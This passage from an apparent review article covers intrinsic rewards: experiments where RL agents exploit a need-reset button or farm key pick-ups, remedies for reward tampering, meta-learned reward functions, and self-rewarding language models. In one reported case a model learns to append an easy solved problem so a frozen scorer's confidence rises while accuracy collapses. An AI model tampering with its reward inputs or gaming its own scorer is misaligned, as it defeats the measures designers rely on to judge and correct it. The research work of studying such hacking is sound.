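- The need to explore fell by 0.1 when the agent saw a view that was new in that episode.
- The need to grasp fell to zero when it picked something up.
- The need to open fell to zero when it changed the state of a door.

In KeyCorridor, only picking up the key and opening the locked door relieved the second and third needs. All three needs started at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount each step. The drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75.

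Metoyer then gave the agent a way to cheat by changing MiniGrid's seventh action, "done", which normally does nothing in these tasks, so that it set all three needs to zero. Choosing "done" on the first step then earned the full 0.75.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic method. PPO estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and usually rescales these estimates so that their spread is similar in every batch. Metoyer trained agents with and without this rescaling, using 20 seeds for each setting. Each seed was a separate training run of two million steps with a different random starting point. A seed counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes near the end of training.

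| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved with reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents succeeded in 2 of 80 seeds with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. With rescaling, agents with resettable needs also did worse than agents with no needs. PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 seeds from the task reward alone, but in 1 of 20 when it also had resettable needs growing at 1/160. Without rescaling, PPO never succeeded from the task reward alone, so any harm from resettable needs could not be measured there.

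The failed agents pressed the button on 6 to 10 percent of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 percent when they grew fast. An agent that chose its seven actions at random would press it on 14 percent. Their other choices also stayed close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Even so, in a replay, the trained agents collected 93 to 96 percent of the maximum possible homeostatic reward.

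### The best policy presses the button and still solves the task

An agent that never solves the task gets no external reward, so its total return is at most 0.75, however often it presses. A typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps to solve, which gives an external reward of about 0.98, or about 0.83 after discounting with γ = 0.99. The discounted reward alone is more than 0.75, and an agent that presses once and then walks to the goal earns about 1.5 in total.

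Metoyer checked this in 200 layouts of each task by finding the shortest solution and computing its return with and without button presses. In every layout and at every growth rate used with the reset action, solving the task returned more than 0.75. The best routes with presses used one or two and returned at least 1.46, while the failed agents averaged about 0.7.

Exact calculations on a smaller grid showed the same pattern. Under the best policy, the agent pressed once before reaching the goal when needs grew at 1/160, and twice when they grew at 1/40. At the slower rate, the press raised the agent's return by only 0.012.

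In Metoyer's grids, the policy with the highest return would have solved the task, as the designer wanted, so the failure lies in the learner. A better learner would press once or twice and then open the door. In GrHDP's double sum, by contrast, the detour is the best policy, so a better learner would be more likely to find it.

The reward formula partly explains the failure. If the agent has not pressed the button, opening its first door removes a need of at least 0.5 and so earns at least 0.25. Ten steps after a press, with needs growing at 1/160 per step, opening the same door earns only (10/160)², or about 0.004. Pressing the button therefore removes nearly all of the reward that would have led the agent through the door.

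An agent that loses that guidance should do no worse than one with only the task reward, so the presses must also do some harm. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting at random presses about 91 times in a full episode and so keeps its needs low without learning anything. Training then mostly adjusts when the agent presses, because it gets relief often but rarely reaches the goal. In DoorKey with rescaling, presses rose early in training to 25 percent of actions at the slower growth rate and 71 percent at the faster one, then fell.

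Of the 80 DoorKey agents, 79 reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps, but 77 of those later failed. Only seven of the 77 had begun to learn the task before getting worse. The other 70 had apparently found the goal by chance and learned little from it.

Metoyer did not test this explanation directly. PPO also gives a small bonus for keeping the policy random, and all the runs used the same bonus. Varying that bonus would be a good next test, because the failed policies were so close to random.

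### Charging for each press

Metoyer also subtracted a penalty from the task reward each time the agent pressed. These runs used DoorKey with rescaling, and the needs grew at a rate of 1/160.

| Cost per press | Seeds solved | Median episode length | Presses per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 steps | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 steps | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 steps | 1.0 |
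| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 steps | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the agent solved the task again in all 20 seeds. Metoyer had predicted that it would do so in only about three.

The drive's growth between presses may explain why a penalty of 0.1 was enough and 0.01 was not. If nothing else relieves the needs, the drive n steps after a press is 3(n/160)², which passes 0.01 after about ten steps and 0.1 after about 30. With the 0.01 penalty, the agents pressed about once every 23 steps, which still brought an immediate net gain in reward. With the 0.1 penalty, pressing that often would have lost reward every time.

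With a penalty of 0.1, the agents still learned more slowly than they did without the button. Their success rate averaged 60 percent over all of training, compared with 90 percent without the button.

Penalising the agent for tampering with its needs is easy in a grid world, where tampering is a single labelled action. But a designer whose program can detect a press of the reset button could probably disable the button instead. In a larger system, the agent might change its need variables through a file, a sensor or a bug that the designer has not noticed and so has set no penalty for using.

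### Farming a real event

The agent could also exploit its needs without the button. Picking up the key relieved the need to grasp, so it could drop the key, wait for the need to grow and pick the key up again. Metoyer calls this farming. Farming lowers the need only when the agent actually picks up the key, whereas pressing reset lowers it even if the agent is holding nothing.

In DoorKey with rescaling but no reset action, farming became more common as needs grew faster. The agent farmed in none of 20 seeds at a growth rate of 1/160, but in four at 1/60, nine at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. It did not farm in any seed at any of the growth rates that Metoyer tried without rescaling.

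Farming did not benefit the agents either. At a growth rate of 1/20, the farmers kept the need to grasp low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum, and their homeostatic return was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. Metoyer suspected that the habit formed before the agents had found the goal. But 10 of 20 agents still farmed when they started their early training episodes in the room with the goal, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.

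The bound did limit how much reward agents could get from farming. For comparison, Metoyer trained agents on a constant bonus for each event, which has no limit. All 20 farmed it even without rescaling, with about 297 pick-ups and a return of 77 per episode. The reward from the television in the noisy TV experiment has no limit either.

In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training but almost all of them stopped, and every seed solved the task.

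### Subgoals in the form of needs

Without the reset action, the homeostatic reward with rescaling and a growth rate of 1/160 raised the number of solved DoorKey seeds from 11 to 20. Metoyer tested whether recurring needs caused this improvement and found no evidence that they did. Agents whose needs never grew back first solved the task after a median of about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 for agents whose needs did grow back. When only the need to explore remained, agents solved 11 of 20 seeds at the slowest growth rate and none at 1/160. Agents with a standard novelty bonus solved 17.

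The benefit came mainly from the needs to grasp and open, which reward the agent for steps the task requires. In effect, the designer had supplied a list of subgoals. If a task required leaving doors shut, the need to open would reward the agent for doing the wrong thing.

### How far the results reach

The gap between 2 and 71 solved seeds is far too large to be chance, but it comes from one author's work with one learning algorithm, PPO, in two small grids. The button was always available, and PPO's settings stayed the same apart from the rescaling and, in one run, the discount factor.

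Metoyer worked out the bound and the layout checks only after the experiments finished. The checks assume that the agent sees the whole grid, but the real agent saw only a 7-by-7 patch in front of it. A solution that is best with full sight may be harder to justify for an agent that has to look for the key.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before most rounds of training. Nine of the 23 hypotheses were unsupported, including one that farming would carry over to KeyCorridor. The paper reports them all, which makes selective reporting less likely, although the only evidence of when the predictions were written is Metoyer's own statement.

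The program also had a flaw that made it miss door openings during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the game, and both pick-ups and door openings on the last step of an episode. The main result probably does not depend on this flaw. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), which used a corrected program and a different set of needs, a free reset also cut success from 20 of 20 seeds to 4 of 20.

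### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

Metoyer classifies the reset as tampering with the reward function's inputs, as Everitt and colleagues use the term. The formula for the drive stays the same, but the need levels no longer reflect what the agent has done. A button that rewrote the formula, for example to give a reward of 1 at every step, would tamper with the function itself.

The classification depends on what the designer counts as part of the reward function. The need levels are variables in the same program as the formula, and a designer who included them in the function would classify the reset differently. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on such a choice. The classification matters because the two problems have different remedies.

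In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world designed to study changes to the reward function, the function initially favours rocks by mistake. The agent can visit the user to have it corrected, or use certain squares to change it. An ordinary agent uses those squares to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects them all.

One remedy is for the agent to judge future outcomes by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by switching to one that gives higher rewards. But if the agent also foresees that a correction from the user would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function would always guide it neither seeks nor avoids the correction. In the example, it passes the user, accepts the change and gathers diamonds.

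Another remedy is to treat the user's feedback as evidence about what the user wants. An agent has no reason to forge evidence it is trying to learn from. However, the designer must specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes, and a mistake there can make the agent ignore a valid correction. Alternatively, the agent can work out which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. With either method, the agent might still pressure the user for information.

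None of these methods would stop Metoyer's agent, because the reset does not change the reward function. To deal with false inputs, Everitt and colleagues propose a reward that depends on the whole history of observations and actions. In DoorKey, the program could compute each need from the record of pick-ups, door openings and new views, and ignore button presses. This would work because the program can reliably recognise each event. In a harder task, a designer who could specify exactly which histories to reward might find it easier to program the behaviour directly.

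A reward could also depend on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its camera may still know that no diamond is there, in which case a reward based on that belief would be zero. But the designer would need a reliable way to interpret the agent's beliefs, and further training can change how the agent represents them.

Everitt and colleagues ask whether an agent has any reason to tamper. The bound in Metoyer's experiment leaves a small reason, because the agent still gains from a press as long as it doesn't give up the task. PPO failed even though the best policy gained only 0.012 from tampering on the small grid. A history-based reward would remove the reason to tamper, because a press would no longer relieve any need.

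## Reward functions found by search

In the reset experiments, Metoyer chose the three needs and their growth rates by hand. A designer can instead write only a measure of success and let a program search for the internal reward that leads agents to score best on it.

Early simulations borrowed this approach from evolution. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes simulated creatures that inherited a network for scoring their situation and learned during their lives to raise that score. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) argues that this kind of built-in evaluation has to evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates.

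### The best reward for a limited agent

In 2010, Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. The designer supplies a set of candidate reward functions and a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life. The optimal reward is

R* = argmax over R of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns only from reward R, and E is the average over environments drawn at random from a chosen range. Only the outer search uses F.

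The obvious candidate is the fitness function itself. If the set of candidate rewards includes it, the optimal reward does at least as well on average, and may do much better when the agent is limited.

In one test, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions on a Q-learning agent in a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box always contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. Each reward function's fitness was the number of meals the agent ate.

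In one version of the test, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness. The best reward still favoured being hungry with a box open over other hungry states, so the agent learned the way to the boxes during this period and could start eating as soon as food appeared. It ran back and forth between the boxes, while an agent with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Some other rewards made agents open the boxes even more often, but those agents neglected to eat and scored lower.

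Even adding a constant to the reward can change how a limited learner behaves. A reward of 1 for eating and 0 otherwise ranks policies in the same order as a reward that also deducts a little for every hungry step. But the agent's value estimates start near zero, so the deduction soon lowers its estimates for actions it has tried below those for actions it hasn't, which leads it to explore. Singh and colleagues suggest that the plain 1-or-0 reward did far worse than the best one because it lacks this effect.

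In the other test, the agent had a poor model of its world. It looked for a worm at the ends of three corridors, and each time it ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors. The agent could see the worm only when standing on it and could not remember where it had looked. When rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck and ate less than an agent that moved at random. The best reward gave some weight to eating and a relatively large weight to actions the agent had not taken recently, which made it search the corridors systematically.

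An agent with enough time and full information could learn the best policy from its fitness alone. The rewards found by search make up for the time or information these agents lack, and they can only do this by changing which policy earns the most reward. A potential-based bonus leaves that policy unchanged, and its influence fades as the agent learns. In the box world, it might have faded before any food appeared.

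According to Barto, the search can build in whatever stays the same across environments, such as the fact that food comes from boxes, while the agent has to learn what varies, such as which corners hold the boxes.

The researchers still decided what the reward could depend on. The search could find a reward tied to the boxes only because the candidate reward functions took the state of the boxes as an input. Which reward function the search finds also depends on the learner. If the worm-hunting agent could remember where it had looked, a large bonus for neglected actions might only distract it.

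### Training the reward through the policy's update

Testing every candidate works for a few numbers but not for a neural network with thousands of weights. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with gradients. Their agent has a policy with weights θ and a reward network with weights η, and both learn during the same run:

1. The agent plays for a while with its current policy.
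2. The program updates the policy from θ to θ′, using a reward that includes the reward network's output.
3. It estimates how a small change in θ′ would change the external return.
4. It calculates how a small change in η would have changed θ′.
5. It multiplies these two results and moves η in the direction that raises the external return.

The last three steps apply the chain rule:

∇_η J_ex = ∇_θ′ J_ex · ∇_η θ′

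Here J_ex is the expected external return. Step 4 is possible because the policy update is a formula that contains the internal reward. As *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) explains, most common update rules are differentiable, so a program can also differentiate through a series of updates. Step 3 would normally require fresh experience with the new policy. To save time, the program reuses the old experience and weights each action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose it than the old policy was.

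Suppose an agent chooses between left and right, and only right earns an external reward of 1. Its probability of choosing right is 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so each choice is equally likely at first. The policy has a learning rate of 0.4 and learns only from the internal reward, which starts at 0 for both choices.

If the agent goes right and receives internal reward r, the policy update gives θ′ = 0.4 × 0.5 × r = 0.2r, where 0.5 is the gradient of the log-probability. Near θ = 0, the probability of going right rises by 0.25 per unit of θ. Each unit of r adds about 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the external return, so the program raises r. If the agent goes left, the same calculation gives −0.05, so the program lowers the internal reward for going left.

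In the main version of the method, the policy learns from the sum of the external and internal rewards. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 15 Atari games against an ordinary actor-critic agent. The internal reward raised the score in all 15 games, and by more than 10 percent in nine. The comparison is biased toward the new method, because Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for it in each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings.

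Another test used five simulated robots that received their external reward only once every 20 steps. With the same settings for every robot, the internal reward significantly improved learning in four of them and worsened it in the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant.

A variant tested on the same robots comes closer to an agent without external reward, because its policy learned from the internal reward alone. It did about as well as the main version on three robots, better on one and worse on another. A constant reward for staying upright could not have produced these results, because it would not reward moving forward.

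This variant uses the external reward in the outer loop for every update of the reward network, but no longer uses it to update the policy. The designer still has to supply a score, which He and Zhong's pendulum controller did not need. If the internal reward leads the policy to behave badly, the external return falls and the outer loop corrects the internal reward. Nothing corrects the score itself, so if a game has a bug that gives out points, the outer loop will train an internal reward that leads the policy to the bug.

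### A reward that remembers earlier attempts

The 2018 method evaluates an internal reward by its effect on the next policy update. That is too early to measure the benefit of exploration, which may lower the external return at first and raise it only many attempts later. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, therefore trained the reward to maximise the external return over an agent's lifetime, which could include hundreds of attempts.

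Each life begins with a random policy, so only the reward network carries knowledge from one life to the next. The policy learns from the internal reward alone. The program differentiates through only a limited number of policy updates, and a second network estimates the external return for the rest of the life.

In one test, a hidden goal stayed in the same place for the 200 attempts that made up an agent's life, then moved for the next life. Although nobody had written a curiosity bonus, the learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then favoured going straight back to it. Hand-designed curiosity rewards also made agents explore, but kept distracting them after they had found the goal.

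In another test, two objects swapped values every 250 attempts. A few attempts before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that was currently best. This made the policy less committed and helped it adapt quickly.

Both rewards depend on regularities in the training environments. If some rooms had a second, more valuable goal, a reward that stops exploration once the agent finds the first goal would keep it from finding the second. If the objects stopped swapping, a reward that prepares the agent for the swap would needlessly disrupt a good policy.

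A learned reward can also train agents that differ from those used in the search. Zheng and colleagues learned a reward using actor-critic agents, and it also worked for Q-learning agents and for agents whose controls were reversed, with left swapped for right and up for down. RL², a method that transfers a learned policy instead of a reward, did better with the original controls but poorly with the reversed ones, because its policy had learned which actions to take. The learned reward remained useful because it was based on where the agent ended up.

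The reward network still needs the external reward after its own training ends. Its input is the agent's whole history, including every external reward so far, and it uses those rewards to detect that the agent has found the goal. If a designer switched off the external reward for a new agent, the network would not have that information.

### Learning the whole update rule

The outer loop can also train the rule that turns rewards into policy changes. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) uses a neural network as this rule. The network's inputs include the external reward, the probability of the chosen action and a list of 30 numbers that the agent produces for each state. Its output determines how to adjust both the policy and those numbers.

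The numbers had no meaning at the start, but during training they came to encode something like the value of a state, although the design included no critic. The network trained only on small grid worlds and simple chains of states, yet agents trained with the resulting rule also learned to play Atari games.

*Disco RL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger version, in which one rule was trained on a population of agents playing 57 Atari games. The rule also worked well in two collections of environments not used in its training. A second rule was trained on all three sets, and agents using either rule then learned unfamiliar games such as NetHack and Sokoban. Across these benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods. Some of the agents' predictions were about upcoming large rewards and how random the policy was about to become.

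In an ordinary policy update, the return determines how strongly to reinforce an action. The 2020 network's output replaces the return, so a learned rule can act much like an internal reward. But the agents still receive an external reward at every step, and the outer loop uses it again to evaluate the rule. These results show that a designer can automate the learning method but still needs a score for the task.

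There is little evidence on which kind of outer search works best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe lack of comparisons between methods.

### A search over twelve numbers

A reward found by search is easier to inspect if it has few parameters. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer kept the homeostatic formula from the reset experiments and used search to set its parameters. The agent again received the internal reward in addition to the task's external reward.

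The reward had four needs, each tied to a generic event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. The search set each need's weight in the drive, how much the event reduced the need, and how fast the need grew back. Weights could be negative, so a candidate reward could also penalise an event.

Metoyer compared random search with CMA-ES, using 120 candidates for each. CMA-ES draws ten candidates at a time from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them.

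Each candidate was used to train agents on two tasks, with three random seeds per task. The tasks were DoorKey, from the reset experiments, and UnlockPickup, in which the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box. This took 1,440 training runs, and retesting the three best candidates from each search took another 120. The score was the area under the learning curve, which is the average success rate over training. An agent that fails for the first half of training and always succeeds afterwards scores 0.5.

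The best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 in the search, and the best random-search candidate scored 0.610. All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower on fresh seeds, where the one Metoyer kept scored 0.596, against 0.632 for the random-search winner. One likely reason for the drop is that the search used only three seeds per task, so a candidate could reach the top partly by luck.

Random search may have done so well because only a few choices mattered. Candidates tended to score higher if they had positive weights on pick-ups and doors and if those two needs never grew back. About one in 16 random candidates meets all four conditions, so 120 draws should include seven or eight of them.

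### A task that the search had not used

Metoyer then trained new agents on both tasks and on a version of KeyCorridor with several closed doors, which was not used in the search. Each cell gives the average area under the learning curve and the number of seeds solved out of 20.

| Reward added to the task reward | KeyCorridor (not in search) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES winner | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
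| Random-search winner | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Bonus for new views | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| None | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

On KeyCorridor, agents with the CMA-ES reward learned far more than agents with only the task reward, which almost never succeeded. But most agents with the CMA-ES reward still failed too often to count as having solved the task. Agents with the hand-designed reward from the earlier reset experiments solved it in every seed.

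That reward had an advantage on KeyCorridor because two of its needs responded only to the key and the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where they responded to any pick-up or door, it did much worse than the searched reward. The search therefore produced a reward that is useful across tasks, but a designer who knows which events matter can still do better on a particular task.

The CMA-ES winner rewards the first pick-up, the first drop and the first door of each episode, and only its need for new views builds up again. In KeyCorridor, the agent may use up the door reward on an ordinary door before it reaches the locked one. Metoyer suggests this as a reason for the weaker result, but the records do not include door openings, so nobody can check it from the existing runs. The two rewards also differ in more than one way, and transfer was tested on only one new task.

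The first drop earns the largest reward for a single event, about 0.24. This probably reflects the training tasks, since an agent in these worlds can carry only one object at a time and has to put the key down before it can pick up the box. But the best reward function found by random search slightly penalises drops and did about as well on both training tasks, so the drop reward may not be necessary.

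### A shortcut that the search had not included

For the final test, Metoyer trained agents on DoorKey again with the CMA-ES reward and added the reset action from the earlier experiments. The prediction, published before the search began, was that learning would collapse if a reset at the start of an episode gave a positive reward. With the winning weights, this reset gave a reward of 0.64, the highest internal reward possible in an episode.

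| | Without reset action | With reset action |
|---|---|---|
| Average learning-curve area | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Seeds solved | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average internal return per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The internal return went up as the agents got worse at the task. The area of 0.136 is lower than the 0.286 for agents with no internal reward, although those runs used different seeds. As in the earlier experiments, the agents did not press constantly. Late in training, they pressed on 7.9 percent of steps, less often than if they had chosen at random, and their other actions also stayed close to random.

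The search could not have ruled this out, because it ranked rewards only by what agents did in worlds without the button. Two rewards can produce identical behaviour in those worlds and still respond to a reset in opposite ways. The example below is not from Metoyer's paper, but both rewards fit its formula and limits.

Rewards A and B both have a weight of 0.4 on pick-ups and on doors, and none on drops. The first event of each weighted kind in an episode empties the corresponding need, which never grows back. The need for new views has a weight of 1 in reward A and −1 in reward B. In both, this need does not grow and new views do not affect it, so it stays at its starting level of 0.5 unless the agent resets it.

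| Event | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| First pick-up | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| First door | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| New view | 0 | 0 |
| Reset on the first step | +0.45 | −0.05 |

If the search environments lack the button, the weight on new views never affects the reward, so agents with A and B would learn in the same way and get the same score. The search would therefore not favor B, even though A rewards the agent for pressing the button and B penalizes it. If the environments include the button, agents with A would probably learn worse, and their scores could then distinguish A from B.

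Metoyer therefore recommends including exploits the designer can anticipate, and training on tasks that differ more in structure. This does not help with a bug that nobody has noticed. It also requires a measure of success that the exploit cannot change. If pressing the button also recorded the task as solved, the search would favour the rewards that made agents press it most.

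## Language models that reward their own answers

Metoyer's search for a reward function needed a program that could check whether an agent had solved its task. Language models trained on mathematics usually have such a program. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the program compares each final answer with an answer key, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This external reward requires a trusted answer to every problem, and such answers are hard to obtain for difficult problems. In 2025, several groups began training models on problems without answer keys, using a reward computed from the model's own outputs.

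### Confidence and agreement as rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward the model when these probabilities are far from equal. Their measure is called self-certainty:

self-certainty(o|q) = −1/(|o|·|V|) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log(|V| · p(j | q, o₍<ᵢ₎))

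Here q is the question, o is the model's output, |o| is its length in tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The last term, p(j | q, o₍<ᵢ₎), is the probability of token j at position i, given the question and the output so far. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, equal probabilities of 0.25 would score 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would score 2.08. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a confident mistake scores as high as an equally confident correct answer.

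*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards agreement among the model's own answers. The model's most common answer to a question becomes the pseudo-label, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward of 1. In the example below, the model makes eight attempts at a problem whose correct answer is 15.

| Final answer | Attempts | Reward from the vote | Reward from an answer key |
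|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 9 and 20 | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

Both methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for all attempts at the same question, and divides by their standard deviation. The three attempts that gave the wrong answer, 12, get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, so training makes 12 more likely and the correct answer less likely.

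Three of the eight rewards are still correct, because 7, 9 and 20 are wrong answers and get 0 for not matching the vote. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When one model began training on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, the vote picked the correct answer to only 37 percent of the problems, but 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. The wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the wrong pseudo-label either, so they correctly got 0. But the 92 percent makes the rewards look better than they are, because whenever the vote picks a wrong answer, every reward of 1 goes to a mistake, and GRPO gives those few rewards the largest weight.

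### Gains without an answer key

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a test's questions, without the answers, then measured its accuracy on the same questions. For each question, they took a vote across 64 of the model's attempts and used 32 of those attempts for training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
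| AMC (school competition) | 35.6% → 68.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Some of these large gains probably have little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3 percent of the hardest, which suggests that something other than difficulty was limiting its accuracy. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, near the limit of 3,072. Training cut them to an average of 624 tokens and raised accuracy on those problems to 71.2 percent, while accuracy on the hardest problems rose only to 39.2 percent. Part of the improvement seems to have come from the model learning to finish its answers within the limit.

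The gains also depend on what the model can already do. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) trained a Qwen model by the same method and raised its MATH-500 score from 54.2 to 70.5 percent, but its score on a set of logic problems rose only from 2.2 to 5.2 percent.

Zhao and colleagues tested self-certainty more strictly by training on one set of 7,500 mathematics problems and evaluating on other sets. The table gives their results for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

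| Training reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

In mathematics, rewarding the model by vote worked almost as well as using the answer key. Rewarding self-certainty worked slightly less well there but improved programming, though this training included no programming problems. Zhao and colleagues attribute the programming gain to the reward covering the whole solution instead of only its last line.

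Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen copy assigned very high confidence to the extra text, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the scorer changed along with the model, and they concluded that an up-to-date scorer prevents reward hacking. Longer experiments have since cast doubt on that conclusion.

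### Sharpening the first preference

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (Bingxiang He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied these rewards in theory and in long training runs. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Bingxiang He is a different researcher from Haibo He, who designed the goal network. Zuo also worked on TTRL.

Their argument starts from the usual training objective, which adds up reward and subtracts a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the current policy. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If the pseudo-label stayed fixed and training ran to the end, the new probability would be

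p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In the vote above, three of the eight attempts answered 12. If p is set to that share, 0.375, and β = 1, one full update raises p to 0.62, a second to 0.82 and a third to 0.92. A real update raises p by less. He et al. prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update raises its probability, the model ends up giving that answer every time. They extend the analysis to confidence rewards and call the effect sharpening. Sharpening helps if the most likely answer was correct at the start and does harm if it was not.

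Researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training made the model's most likely answer more probable without changing whether it was right. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

In the TTRL experiments, a small model's average accuracy on AMC ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its first majority vote. Training that only sharpened the model's first answer to each problem could not have raised accuracy above that vote. Learning must have carried over between problems, and He and colleagues found direct evidence of this. They trained on six problems, one at a time, where the most highly rewarded attempt was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. Those two were a favourable choice, because they were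 also the two that the model had corrected when trained on them directly.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a more hopeful theoretical result, that the influence of a poor starting model fades over repeated rounds of self-reward. But the failure this guards against is a model assigning low probability to the response it rates highest, and a model can avoid that failure while still rating the wrong response highest.

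### Rise, then fall

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with an answer key and once with majority votes. At first, the vote-trained model matched or beat the one trained with the answer key on three competition tests. Then the vote-trained model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

One study varied four training settings across five internal rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings found, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems. A study that stops training near the peak will report only the gain. A designer who wants to stop there needs some problems with known answers, because the internal reward doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall.

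The way a model fails depends on the formula:

- Self-certainty and majority voting degraded slowly, and neither collapsed during the first pass through the problems.
- A reward equal to the probability of the whole output made answers too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003.
- Rewards for low entropy, meaning little uncertainty per token, led to repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict its next repetition almost perfectly, which lowers the average.

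Averaging the reward over tokens could fix the bias towards short answers, but the entropy rewards, which are averaged this way, led to padding instead.

### Why a small set of problems is safer

He et al. varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, always training for 600 updates. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. The pattern held in three repeated runs at the smaller sizes.

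Even training on 32 problems with mostly wrong pseudo-labels did no visible damage in an experiment by He and colleagues, who selected problems on which the model usually agreed on a wrong answer. After 100 updates, every vote was wrong, but the model still improved on two competition tests. They suggest that a small set makes the model memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. The model trained on 32 problems moved about half as far from its original output probabilities as the one trained on 512, which supports this explanation. They therefore consider it safe to use these rewards to adapt a model to a small test, as TTRL does, and a run on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 avoided collapse.

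*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a more detailed explanation of collapse. In its extreme form, a language model gives the same answer to every problem, which sharpening on each problem separately cannot explain. Ding's model has N problems with two possible answers each. Some parameters each affect only one problem, and a shared parameter shifts all the answers in the same direction, as a general preference for short answers or for a certain number might.

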